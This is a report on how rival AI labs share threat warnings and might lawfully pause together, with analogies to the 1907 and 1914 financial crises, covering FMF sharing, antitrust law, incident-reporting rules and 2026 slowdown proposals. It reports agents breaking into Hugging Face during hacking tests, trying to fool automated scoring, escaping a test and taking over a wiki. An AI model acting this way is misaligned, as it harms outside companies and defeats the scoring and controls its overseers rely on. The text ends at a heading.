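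Banks could lawfully give the new notes to their depositors, which was a great advantage over loan certificates. Public officials also had to approve each issue. According to the Richmond Fed, the act was a compromise between legislators who wanted a more flexible currency and those who wanted a central bank. It was due to expire on 30 June 1914, but Congress extended it by a year in the Federal Reserve Act of December 1913, which also set up the new central bank.

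The extension turned out to be lucky. When war broke out in Europe in the summer of 1914, foreign investors rushed to sell American securities and take gold home, and the New York Stock Exchange closed on 31 July. Political and administrative delays had kept the Federal Reserve from operating (Silber, 2007, *The Great Financial Crisis of 1914*), so Treasury Secretary William McAdoo used the 1908 act instead.

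The preparations were only partly adequate. The government had already printed and stored a large supply of notes, but banks had formed few currency associations. Many national banks, including the largest in New York, did not qualify for the notes under the original terms. Congress had to amend the act on 4 August to make them eligible, and it also raised the limit from $500 million to more than $1 billion. Banks took out $386 million in notes over the following months, and there was no general suspension of payments.

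The emergency notes probably helped a great deal, since the money supply grew in 1914, whereas it had shrunk after the panic of 1907. Closing the stock exchange also helped by slowing the loss of gold, and the New York Clearing House issued loan certificates again. *Liquidity Provision during the Crisis of 1914* (Jacobson and Tallman, 2013) found that banks gave the notes to customers, typically in $10 bills, and used the certificates, typically for $20,000, to settle debts with each other.

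The certificates also helped institutions that the statute had largely left out. State banks and trust companies could receive emergency notes only if they agreed to join the Federal Reserve, and most declined. Those that belonged to the clearing house could still borrow certificates. Jacobson and Tallman found that deposits grew more at institutions that borrowed only notes or only certificates than at those that borrowed neither. Deposits fell at the national banks that borrowed both, perhaps because they were under the most strain. The comparison suggests that the old private arrangement was still useful alongside the new public one, though it can't prove that the certificates caused the growth.

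The Federal Reserve opened in November 1914. It could lend to its member banks under clear legal authority, which the clearing houses had never had. But *The Federal Reserve System and World War I* points out that its founding act hardly referred to the earlier panics and left its role in a crisis ambiguous. The 1908 act, which did set out a procedure for a panic, expired in mid-1915.

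## Can labs share threat information with their rivals?

Labs can lawfully share most technical warnings with their rivals, and six large developers have had an agreement to do so since March 2025. American antitrust officials have published guidance in favour of sharing information about cyberattacks. The bankers of 1907 had no such official support for their loan certificates. It is much harder to find out how well the sharing works.

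### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, names the FMF's members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meserole is the forum's executive director and was addressing a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. All six companies have signed the agreement. The Frontier Model Forum spent about a year working out with their experts and lawyers what they could exchange, and settled on three categories of information "unique to frontier AI":

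- **Weaknesses** are flaws that compromise a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks or training data that an attacker has poisoned.
- **Threats** are attempts to manipulate a model or gain unauthorised access to it. Members can share who the attackers are, how they get in and which technical traces they leave.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make biological weapons, hacking, or acting without human direction.

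The July break-in at Hugging Face fits these categories only in part. The agents' hacking was clearly a capability of concern. The flaw in JFrog's software is harder to place because it affected any company that ran the program, not just frontier AI labs. But another lab running hacking tests behind the same software would have badly wanted to know about it.

Members exchange information through a private channel that the FMF maintains. Sharing is voluntary, so a lab that finds a flaw decides whether and when to warn the others. Neither the FMF's announcement nor its later update specifies who at a company receives a warning, how soon a lab should send it or whether the recipient has to act on it.

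The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members shared information of all three kinds, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, which could come from either a legitimate researcher or an attacker. Meserole told Congress in June that the forum had "successfully established" its sharing mechanism, but he gave no example of a warning that prevented harm.

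Outsiders can't check much of this. The FMF has not published how many warnings its members sent, how long they took or whether any recipient changed a model as a result. A collection of jailbreaks could be a daily feed of new attacks or a folder of old ones. Outsiders also can't tell whether a member withheld its most embarrassing discoveries. The FMF depends on the companies for support, so it has good reasons to describe the arrangement favourably, though that doesn't make its account false.

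Some of these gaps would be easy to close. The FMF could publish combined figures for all its members, as the New York Clearing House did during banking panics. It could report the number of warnings sent each year and the typical delay between discovery and warning without revealing any jailbreaks. Publishing the count might tempt members to send trivial warnings, and Meserole argued that sharing channels should put useful information ahead of volume. Members would find it harder to improve the delay figure by sending more warnings.

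The agreement also leaves out many companies that could use the warnings, including Mistral, Hugging Face and all the Chinese developers. The FMF said in February that it planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. That order is reasonable if the aim is to protect frontier models, but the victim in July was a company that hosts other people's models. Closing this gap should be easier for the labs than helping the trust companies would have been for New York's banks in 1907, because the banks would have had to lend money, while a warning takes little more effort to send to ten companies than to six.

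### A common enemy

The best-documented case of sharing through the FMF concerns model copying. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies were exchanging information to detect "adversarial distillation" by Chinese competitors. In distillation, a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. This is often legitimate, but the three companies were looking for customers who did it in breach of their terms of service. Bloomberg relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter.

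Rivals may share most easily when they have a common commercial enemy. A lab that reports copying is the victim, so it doesn't have to admit that its safeguards failed or that its agents broke into somebody's servers. It also protects its own revenue, and the company that loses from the exchange takes no part in it. A lab that warns its rivals about its own mistake gets none of these advantages.

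But there was also a safety reason for sharing. Meserole pointed out that distillation can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards, so a copied model could help criminals with requests that the original would refuse. Two months before the Bloomberg story, the FMF had also reported that its members were sharing jailbreaks.

The labs' cooperation on copying may be easier to see than other kinds of sharing. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all complained publicly about copying within twelve days of each other in February 2026, so they had little reason to hide that they were working together on it. A lab that privately warned its rivals about its own failure would probably want to keep the warning secret. We can't conclude from one visible case that other kinds of sharing are rarer, though the commercial explanation is plausible and fits the bankers' preference for paid help over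 unpaid pooling.

### Where antitrust law draws the line

The main official guidance is the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission's *Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing of Cybersecurity Information*, published in April 2014. The agencies wrote that antitrust law should not be a "roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". They said they would judge such sharing under the rule of reason, considering its purpose, the nature of the information and the likely effect on competition.

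Suppose lab A discovers that a jailbreak makes its model write working ransomware. It sends labs B and C the form of the jailbreak, the internet addresses of the accounts that used it and a rule for detecting similar requests. Labs B and C can start blocking the attack right away, and they learn almost nothing about lab A's business. This warning is unlikely to cause antitrust trouble. The agencies used very similar examples in 2014, including the digital fingerprint of a virus and the source address of an attack.

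Now suppose lab A adds that it found the jailbreak while testing its next model, that it has delayed the model's launch from 3 March to April, and that it plans to raise the price of its coding service to pay for more monitoring. Lab B doesn't need these details to stop the ransomware, but it now knows that it has several extra weeks before it faces a new competitor, and that it could raise its own price with less fear of losing customers to lab A. The agencies list current and future prices, output and business plans among the information that can raise antitrust concerns. If lab B replied that it would raise its price too, the emails could become evidence of price fixing. The genuine warning would not excuse the rest, because the agencies said that antitrust problems could arise if companies used sharing as a cover for limiting competition.

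Lab A can avoid most of the risk by using a standard form with no space for commercial details, and by having a lawyer approve it before an emergency. The risk is harder to avoid when the warning is about a capability of concern. The 2014 statement relies heavily on a letter the Justice Department sent in 2000 to the Electric Power Research Institute, a nonprofit that wanted energy companies to exchange information about cyberattacks, perhaps eventually in real time. The department had no objection as long as participants discussed only security, and not prices, purchasing or future product innovation. A warning that an unreleased model has learned to escape from its tests is partly about a future product, so it may not meet that condition.

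Lab A could describe the behaviour and the kind of test without giving the model's name, size or launch date. That would probably be enough in most cases, although its rivals might still guess that a stronger model was coming.

Sharing information about copying carries a different legal risk, because it concerns competitors. A lab that tells another which accounts are harvesting answers is passing on threat intelligence, but an agreement among labs not to serve a particular Chinese company would be closer to a boycott. In a 1998 letter about the Year 2000 computer bug, which the agencies cite in their statement, the Justice Department said it would be concerned if companies used a repair programme to agree not to deal with certain suppliers. The same concern would presumably apply to customers. Meserole said that guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

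The 2014 statement has other limits. It deals with cybersecurity, so it may not cover a jailbreak that produces instructions for a biological weapon. It draws on the general guidelines for collaboration among competitors that the agencies withdrew in December 2024. It also describes how officials intended to enforce the law, and offers companies neither liability protection nor a safe harbour, as the law firm Venable noted in *FTC and DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing Cybersecurity Information* (2014).

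A 2015 law gave cybersecurity sharing stronger legal protection, but it was nearing its expiry in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). In June 2026, Meserole was still asking for clear guidance on what antitrust and export-control law let companies share. The distinction between technical warnings and business plans seems sound, but a cautious lawyer could find reasons to delay a warning that should go out within hours.

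### Telling governments instead

A lab that reports an incident to a government has not warned its rivals. The table compares the FMF's voluntary channel with the main reporting laws.

| | FMF agreement | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns of it | Rival members | State emergency office | State financial services department | The European Commission's AI Office |
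| Obligation | Voluntary | Mandatory | Mandatory from January 2027 | Mandatory |
| Usual time limit | None announced | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Near misses | Members may share them | Mostly outside the law | Mostly outside the law | Unclear |

Even the Hugging Face break-in may not have been reportable in California. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) compares the break-in with the state's definition of a critical safety incident, which New York and Illinois have also adopted. Only the part of the definition about a model that deceives its developer could apply, and the incident has to meet all three conditions in that part.

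The first condition is that the model used deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls or monitoring. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought this was uncertain because the agents might have just been using every available means of solving their task. METR and Redwood Research later found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how to fool the automatic scoring, which makes deception more plausible. It is still debatable whether a scoring system counts as a control.

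The deception must also have happened outside a test designed to provoke it. This condition is easier to meet, because OpenAI was testing hacking skills and had not planned an attack on a real company. Finally, the deception must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest condition, because nobody was hurt and the financial harm was limited.

OpenAI therefore had a reasonable argument that California did not require a report. A report would have added little anyway, because these laws require little more than the date and a brief summary, as Arnold and Llerena note. They want legislators to lower the reporting threshold, cover unreleased models and let governments pass warnings to vulnerable companies. The last change would matter most for coordination between labs.

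European law probably covered the incident. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office, according to actlegal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. They add that OpenAI disclosed it to the AI Office.

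The act exempts research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market. According to MLex (2026), the exemption does not extend to testing in the real world, but it is unclear whether it covers a model that escapes from a test that was supposed to be contained. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the reporting duty starts only when a model goes on the market, and that OpenAI blamed the break-in mainly on a research model it had never released. GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, and Arnold and Llerena describe only the other model as unreleased. If the escape had involved only an unreleased model, OpenAI might have had no duty to report it.

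The threshold for a "serious" incident is also uncertain. In September 2026, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that OpenAI had filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. The same month, OpenAI did file a report about a German wiki that its agents had taken over. Outside researchers had discovered the takeover, so even a strict duty to report would not have produced an early warning. Freshfields notes that the Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents covers only high-risk AI systems, which have a separate reporting rule, not general-purpose models.

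The EU can at least ask labs further questions. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to a summary of that story in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office requested information after deciding that the documents the companies had volunteered weren't enough. A regulator with these powers may eventually learn more than any rival would, but probably too late to help a rival with the same flaw.

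### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, governments and AI companies in Paris signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), which covers warnings between companies as well as reports to governments. The signers commit to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems, and call rapid alerts essential. They want to include "material precursor signals of serious harm", which would cover near misses.

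The declaration's wording is much weaker on cooperation between rival labs. The signers "recognize the value" of sharing timely information between AI companies, and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks teeth. That criticism is fair on shared alerts, because the signers did not create a channel, set a deadline or say who would send the first alert.

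The list of signers changed almost immediately. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies on the first day, with the declaration still open to others. The Dutch government's version of 10 November adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the Japanese company Sakana AI, for a total of nine governments and nine companies.

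The United States and China did not sign the Paris Call, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussions. Google, Meta and Amazon did not sign either, so only half of the FMF's members did. Hugging Face and Mistral signed, but neither belongs to the FMF. The two arrangements could complement each other if somebody connected them. For now, OpenAI could send a confidential warning to Google through the FMF, but the Paris Call gives it no comparable way to reach Hugging Face.

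### Why labs stay silent

Liability is probably the hardest obstacle to remove, because a warning or report can become evidence against the lab that sent it. The European Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This may reassure a lab about the regulator, but a victim's lawyers could still use the facts in the report.

Concern for their reputations also discourages labs from being open. Arnold and Llerena warn that when reporting is voluntary, companies that come forward attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. The EU's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic look like an example, since both had already disclosed a good deal. But they also had the best-known incidents, so the AI Office might have questioned them anyway.

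Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies anonymise and combine their reports. This could work for a regulator that wants to follow trends, but it would help rivals less in an emergency. The FMF has only six member companies, so the five that receive an anonymous warning could often guess who sent it. A rule that made every lab report similar incidents would help more, because a report would no longer single out the company that made it.

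Trade secrets are easier to protect, because lab B can block a jailbreak without knowing how lab A trained its model, and the FMF's narrow categories keep most of the valuable information out of the exchange. Meserole also asked for clarity about when the public could obtain information that companies had voluntarily given to government agencies. The request is reasonable, but a broad exemption from disclosure would make the labs' claims even harder to check.

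Labs have good security reasons to withhold some information. A detailed warning can also serve as instructions for an attack, and a shared collection of jailbreaks would attract thieves. Sending warnings to fewer companies reduces this risk but leaves more companies unprotected. Arnold and Llerena propose that where a full report would interfere with fixing the problem, the law should require only a simple notice at first, with the details to follow. Labs could do much the same with each other, first listing the signs to look for and then sharing the full method once the recipients have a defence in place.

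### Is there an American centre for sharing?

Many American industries have an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC), through which companies exchange warnings about cyberattacks. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed one for AI, but it is unclear whether this centre has opened.

The nearest equivalent is a coordination group that the White House announced on 14 July 2026. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), a Reuters story, describes it as a way for AI developers and providers of essential services to share vulnerabilities they have found in their software and avoid duplicating work. The White House cyber director said that developers of open-source models were taking part but did not name them. The project also aims to patch the flaws, and Law360's *White House Unveils New AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*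 calls it a "clearinghouse".

The group has little in common with the bankers' clearing houses beyond the name. It deals with flaws that AI finds in ordinary software, such as a hospital's or a power company's. It might have suited the JFrog flaw well, but it is less clearly the place to warn a rival about a new jailbreak or a model that has started to evade its monitors.

Meserole advised Congress to strengthen existing channels rather than build new institutions, because companies already trust them and they would be quicker to adapt. The FMF runs one of those channels, so it has a stake in this advice, but trust does take time to build and is hard to establish during an emergency. The argument is weaker for companies outside the FMF, which have no such channel to strengthen.

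The government's own arrangements also have gaps. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reports that the White House task force did not include CISA, the federal agency responsible for cybersecurity in critical infrastructure. Experts told Geller that without CISA the group could struggle to work with the companies that run such infrastructure. When the task force met on 12 November, it discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks. Those reports would come from the victims, who may not know which lab's model was used.

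## Could labs lawfully agree to pause together?

Under American law, rival labs could probably agree to switch off one dangerous feature for a few days. An open-ended agreement to stop training frontier models would probably be illegal unless a statute required it. No court seems to have ruled on either kind of pause, so these answers rest on older cases about engineers, dentists, grain dealers and college football.

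### A pause in five steps

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett published the most developed proposal for a joint pause in 2023. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, sets out its steps:

1. **Evaluation.** Testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. **Individual pause.** When a model fails a set of tests, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops developing and deploying similar models and publishes no related research.
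3. **Notice and joint pause.** Other developers learn of the failure and stop work on similar models too.
4. **Investigation.** Researchers study the dangerous capability and put safeguards in place.
5. **Resumption.** Developers restart only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

OpenAI did something like steps two, four and five alone in the summer of 2026, and a lab that acts alone has no agreement to defend. The antitrust trouble begins at step three, where lab B stops work on a model that hasn't failed anything. Step five can also cause trouble, because labs that decide together when each may restart have more or less agreed on their launch dates. The word "similar" also needs a definition. A narrow one might miss the next dangerous model, while a broad one could stop most of the industry.

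Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, and Felstead assesses the antitrust risk of each.

| Version | What the labs commit to | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing, though they face public pressure to stop | Low |
| Pausing agreement | A contract to have their models tested, tell each other about failures and stop | High |
| Shared auditor | Separate contracts with one auditor, and a promise to stop when it reports a failure at any lab | Lower than for a direct agreement, but still substantial |
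| Legal requirement | Obeying a law that orders the pause | None from the pause itself |

Anthropic's decision to stop its cybersecurity tests on 23 July looks like voluntary pausing, since there is no sign of an agreement with OpenAI.

OpenAI's charter comes closer to violating antitrust law. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and start assisting it if that rival gets near to building artificial general intelligence first. Felstead thinks a bare promise to stop competing might count as a decision OpenAI made alone. But the rival would presumably have to accept the help, and the charter says OpenAI will work out the details in "case-by-case agreements", which could break Section 1.

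Using a shared auditor is a clever way to try to avoid a contract between rivals. But a failed test at lab A still takes lab B's product off the market, and a court could infer that the labs signed matching contracts because each knew the others would. Felstead thinks an independent auditor with objective tests would give the labs an arguable case for being judged under the rule of reason.

### Why a pause looks like an output restriction

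Courts usually apply the per se rule to agreements that limit output, because they are so likely to harm competition.

Suppose three labs hold back their next models for six months. Their customers keep paying for the current models, and no rival releases a better one that would force a lab to cut its prices. The labs may have paused out of fear, but their customers are no better off than if the labs had paused out of greed.

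The labs could argue that a model in training isn't output yet. That argument would probably fail, because an agreement to delay development also delays the product.

Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a pause needs commitments, notices, verification and penalties to work, and that these same terms prove that competitors made an agreement. New York's banks could put the threat of expulsion into their 1873 agreement without this worry, because Congress did not pass the Sherman Act until 1890.

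If labs agree to pause at all, they are probably safer with a detailed document that includes an end date than with vague terms. A court could infer an agreement even if nothing were in writing, and the labs would then struggle to show that their pause was limited.

Even a pause that the courts would uphold could be expensive to defend. Felstead lists years of litigation, damages of three times the loss, follow-on class actions, and state attorneys general who don't have to follow federal enforcement policy. An informal assurance from federal officials would therefore protect the labs only partly, much as Roosevelt's assurance did not spare US Steel a lawsuit.

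### The engineers who pleaded safety

The biggest legal obstacle to a safety defence is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, a 1978 U.S. Supreme Court case. The society's code of ethics forbade its 69,000 members to compete on price. A client had to choose an engineer by reputation before discussing the fee. If the client insisted on comparing prices first, the engineer had to withdraw.

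The society argued that price competition would push engineers into cheap, inferior work and endanger the public. The trial court never examined whether this was true, and the Supreme Court held that it didn't need to. Under the rule of reason, a court asks whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition. Congress has already decided that competition is good for the public, so courts don't reconsider that question for a particular industry. Justice Stevens called the society's defence a "frontal assault" on the act's basic policy.

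The usual case for a joint pause is that labs in a race will neglect safety, so they should agree to race less. This is uncomfortably similar to the engineers' defence. O'Keefe (2021) notes the close analogy in *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*.

Felstead suggests that a court might treat frontier AI more leniently because its risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who never bought anything from a lab. The distinction is only partly convincing, because a collapsing bridge also kills people who didn't hire the engineer. The Court knew this and still refused to make an exception for work that affects public safety. The scale of the danger is a better argument, but it supports Congress changing the law.

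The decision does leave some room. The society had banned price comparisons on every project, simple or complicated. The Court said the society could ask the trial judge to allow a narrower guideline aimed at deceptively low bids. It also said an engineer who decided alone not to quote a price too early would be safe from antitrust challenge. A bare majority, five of the eight justices who took part, joined the section on the rule of reason.

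### Cases that help the labs

Labs defending a short pause would probably start with the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chicago Board of Trade v. United States* (1918). Chicago's grain exchange held a session called the Call, which usually ended by two in the afternoon. From 1906, between the end of the Call and 9.30 the next morning, members could buy grain on its way to the city only at the Call's closing price. The government argued that powerful traders were fixing a price for much of the day, and that this alone made the rule illegal.

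The Court unanimously disagreed, with one justice not taking part. Justice Brandeis wrote that every agreement about trade restrains somebody, so a court has to look at the business and at the restraint's nature, purpose and effects. The rule covered a small part of the grain and of the business day, and had no appreciable effect on general market prices. It also moved private deals into a public market where more buyers could compete.

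This reasoning could support an equally narrow pause, but the grain dealers won because their rule improved the market. Brandeis warned that good intentions would not save a bad restraint. Intentions matter only because they help a court predict the restraint's effects. The labs would therefore have to show how the pause benefited their customers, as well as what disaster it might have prevented.

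*NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) is less useful. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to apply the per se rule to a college sports association's limits on televised football, because teams can't offer a contest unless they agree on some rules. It still struck down the limits. Labs already sell models without agreeing when to stop, so they can hardly argue that their product depends on such an agreement.

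O'Keefe offers a different route, through professional rules. He draws three conditions from the cases: a professional body must issue the rule, the rule must not directly affect prices or output, and it must address a market failure, such as customers knowing much less than the professionals who serve them. In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), for example, the Supreme Court required a full rule-of-reason analysis of dentists' limits on advertising, partly because patients find it hard to judge a dentist's work.

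An ethical code that forbade AI engineers to build unsafe systems might meet these conditions. O'Keefe compares it with medical rules against unscientific treatment, to which a federal appeals court declined to apply the per se rule in 1983. He also cites an engineering ethics board that told a computer engineer not to write software that understated a power plant's pollution. Apart from the 1978 case, he knows of no antitrust challenge to the engineers' ethical rules.

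O'Keefe claims only that there is a respectable argument for judging the code under the rule of reason, and doesn't predict that the code would survive. His argument also fits a pause among companies poorly. Labs have a large financial interest in when their rivals release models, and a general halt is much closer to limiting output than a refusal to build a defective product is. The market failure must also hurt customers, so the danger to everybody else doesn't count. A professional body would also have to write its code well before an emergency.

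### A 72-hour stop and an open-ended halt

Consider two invented agreements among labs A, B and C, which together sell most frontier models.

In the first, lab A finds that a malicious document can make its model send a customer's passwords to a stranger. The flaw is in the feature that lets the model open files, and the models of labs B and C have the same flaw. All three labs agree to switch off that feature at noon on Monday for no more than 72 hours. They keep selling everything else. Each lab may restore the feature earlier if its own repair passes a test, and the labs don't discuss prices or new models.

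This resembles the grain exchange's rule. The stop is brief, covers one feature and protects customers from a flaw they can't see. A court would probably apply the rule of reason and probably uphold the stop.

The labs would find it hardest to explain why they needed an agreement. Lab A could have sent a warning and let the others decide for themselves, which would have been legally safer. A good answer is that the first lab to switch off the feature would show attackers where to look in the other two models. The real reason a lab hesitates may be that it fears losing customers to a rival that leaves the feature on, but that would be a bad answer, because competition law exists largely to stop companies from protecting each other from such losses.

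In the second agreement, the same labs promise not to train any model more capable than their current best until all three agree that it is safe to continue. They set no end date and define no test for safety. The halt covers their most important future products, and any lab that is behind can prolong it by withholding consent. The labs argue that competition has become too dangerous, which is the same defence that failed for the engineers. There is a serious risk that a court would apply the per se rule, and the labs would have a weak case even under the rule of reason.

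Most realistic pauses would fall somewhere between these two.

| Term | Lower risk | Higher risk | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | One flawed feature | All frontier training | How a court would treat a halt to one training method |
| Duration | A fixed end date | Until the rivals agree to restart | Whether repeated extensions would look like one long halt |
| Trigger | A specific flaw or failed test | General concern about the race | Whether a court would trust a test that the labs designed |
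| Who decides | An independent evaluator | A vote of the competitors | Whether separate contracts with the evaluator still add up to an agreement among labs |

The scope of a pause probably matters most. A three-day halt to all sales would still be an agreement to cut output, and the labs could not count on its brevity to make it lawful. The 72-hour stop would cover only one defective feature, even if difficult repairs extended it to two weeks. But the labs would need fresh evidence for each extension, since customers would be losing more and the attackers might have moved on.

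Letting an independent evaluator decide could improve the second agreement by removing lab C's power to hold back lab A for commercial reasons. But halting the whole industry's main product would still be more than a minor restraint. A training pause would be easier to defend if it covered a single method that had produced models able to evade monitoring, ended after a month, and left each lab free to resume sooner with a safer method. A cautious lawyer might still advise against it.

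### When the New York Stock Exchange stopped trading

The closure of the New York Stock Exchange in 1914 shows how a joint stop can work, although it settles nothing about Section 1. Noble (1915), who was the exchange's president, describes the decision in *The New York Stock Exchange in the Crisis of 1914*. The other major exchanges had already closed because of the war. On 31 July, a few minutes before trading was due to start, the governing committee voted by a large majority to close. It wanted to prevent a collapse in prices that could have bankrupted brokers and then the banks that had lent to them.

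Noble insisted that the exchange acted without outside help or pressure. Silber (2003), in *What Happened to Liquidity When World War I Shut the NYSE?*, doubts this, because Treasury Secretary McAdoo recalled sending a message that morning suggesting that the exchange close. Noble and McAdoo both had reasons to claim the credit.

A committee of five ran the closure. From 12 August, members could trade through the exchange's own clearing house at no less than the closing prices of 30 July. The committee first wrote that members "may" send their orders there. Some members took this as permission to trade privately as well, so within days the committee changed the word to "must". Labs drafting a pause would have to expect similar loopholes in terms such as "training" or "similar model".

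Meanwhile, brokers began trading in New Street, behind the exchange. The market grew to about 35 brokers, who handled an estimated 8,000 to 12,000 shares a day that autumn, compared with about 250,000 a day in the same stocks before the closure.

The exchange tried to keep this market small. It forbade members to process New Street trades, urged lenders to ignore the prices and persuaded leading newspapers not to publish them regularly. The *Morning Telegraph*, which mostly covered theatre and horse racing, printed them anyway. Using its quotations for 71 stocks, Silber found an average gap between buying and selling prices of 2.47%, compared with 1.34% on the exchange before it closed. Trading in New Street was therefore more expensive, but it was a real market. Although the *Wall Street Journal* had compared New Street prices to discounts of 30 or 40%, they were about 2.5% below the July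 close for much of September and nearly 9% below it in late October.

Noble himself concluded that New Street had done more good than harm, because it let people who urgently needed cash sell their shares. A joint pause might need a similar outlet for urgent work, such as defensive security research. But labs outside the agreement could keep training, and members would have trouble lawfully restraining them. If members pressed cloud companies or customers to shun a developer that refused to stop, the boycott could create a further legal problem.

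The exchange reopened in stages. Members first settled roughly $100 million of trades left over from 30 July, nearly all of them by late September. Trading resumed in bonds on 28 November, in a limited list of shares on 12 December and in the rest three days later. Minimum prices stayed in force until April 1915.

At the start, the committee had not set a test for reopening. Noble attributes the timing of the reopening mainly to rising American exports, which made it easier to pay Europe. Silber argues that the Wilson administration also wanted the new Federal Reserve Banks to open first, and that New Street made the long wait tolerable. Both explanations could be true. The exchange took minutes to decide to close, then stayed closed for more than four months while reasons for keeping it closed accumulated.

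Noble also thought that closing the exchange so quickly would have been legally risky if it had been a corporation. An opponent might have obtained a court order to keep it open, and the damage would have been done before a judge heard the full argument. He therefore considered it an advantage that the exchange was a private association. The Pujo committee, by contrast, had wanted to incorporate the clearing houses so that courts could review what they did. AI labs are already companies, and a judge could block their pause before deciding whether it was legal.

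## What happened when lab leaders proposed to slow down together in 2026?

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down together. Leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, also known as xAI) publicly supported him the same day. Six days later, four customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI under Section 1. Yet the leaders had mostly called for others to act, and their firmest promises were about inspection rather than slowing down.

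### From an option to a plan

Anthropic had raised the idea in June, in an essay on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. According to Lawfare, the company thought the world should have the option of slowing or temporarily stopping work on the most advanced models. Anthropic had in mind a coordinated pause that companies could verify.

In July, more than 1,300 employees of nearly a dozen AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". SmarterX's *OpenAI, Meta, Google and More Just Asked Washington to Slow AI Down* reports that they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. According to The AI Daily Brief, they argued that competitive pressure prevents any company or country from slowing down alone. Everyone signed as an individual, including Amodei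 and OpenAI's chief scientist, so the statement didn't commit any company to anything.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further, for two reasons. AI had advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The Hugging Face break-in had also shown him what a swarm of misaligned agents would try to do. He worried that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That forecast is his own judgement, and although the July agents showed the intent he feared, they showed nothing close to that ability.

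His plan had three steps. First, each lab would give outside evaluators, from groups such as METR, the kind of access its own employees have. The evaluators would check safety practices, report incidents and examine both the finished models and how the lab trains them. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if labs spent it on safety research.

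Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever its rivals did. Only the second step required rivals to agree, and Amodei acknowledged that parts of it were legally difficult. He wanted the US government to mediate the talks "or at least enable" them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

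Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Musk wrote only "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed publicly.

On 14 September, Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). The three labs had therefore been in contact since before Amodei published his essay. Both statements may have weakened OpenAI's legal position.

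| Date (2026) | Step | What companies committed to |
|---|---|---|
| June | Anthropic's essay on a verified pause | Nothing |
| July | The employees' statement | Nothing |
| 12 September | Amodei's essay | Anthropic: outside evaluators |
| 12 September | Replies from three rivals | OpenAI: the same access for evaluators |
| 15 September | OpenAI confirms work with two rivals | Not public |
| 29 September | Six companies sign a White House accord | Controls, audits and regular meetings |
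| November | Amodei's second essay | Anthropic: a 14-day wait before using new models for AI research |

### Buist v. Anthropic

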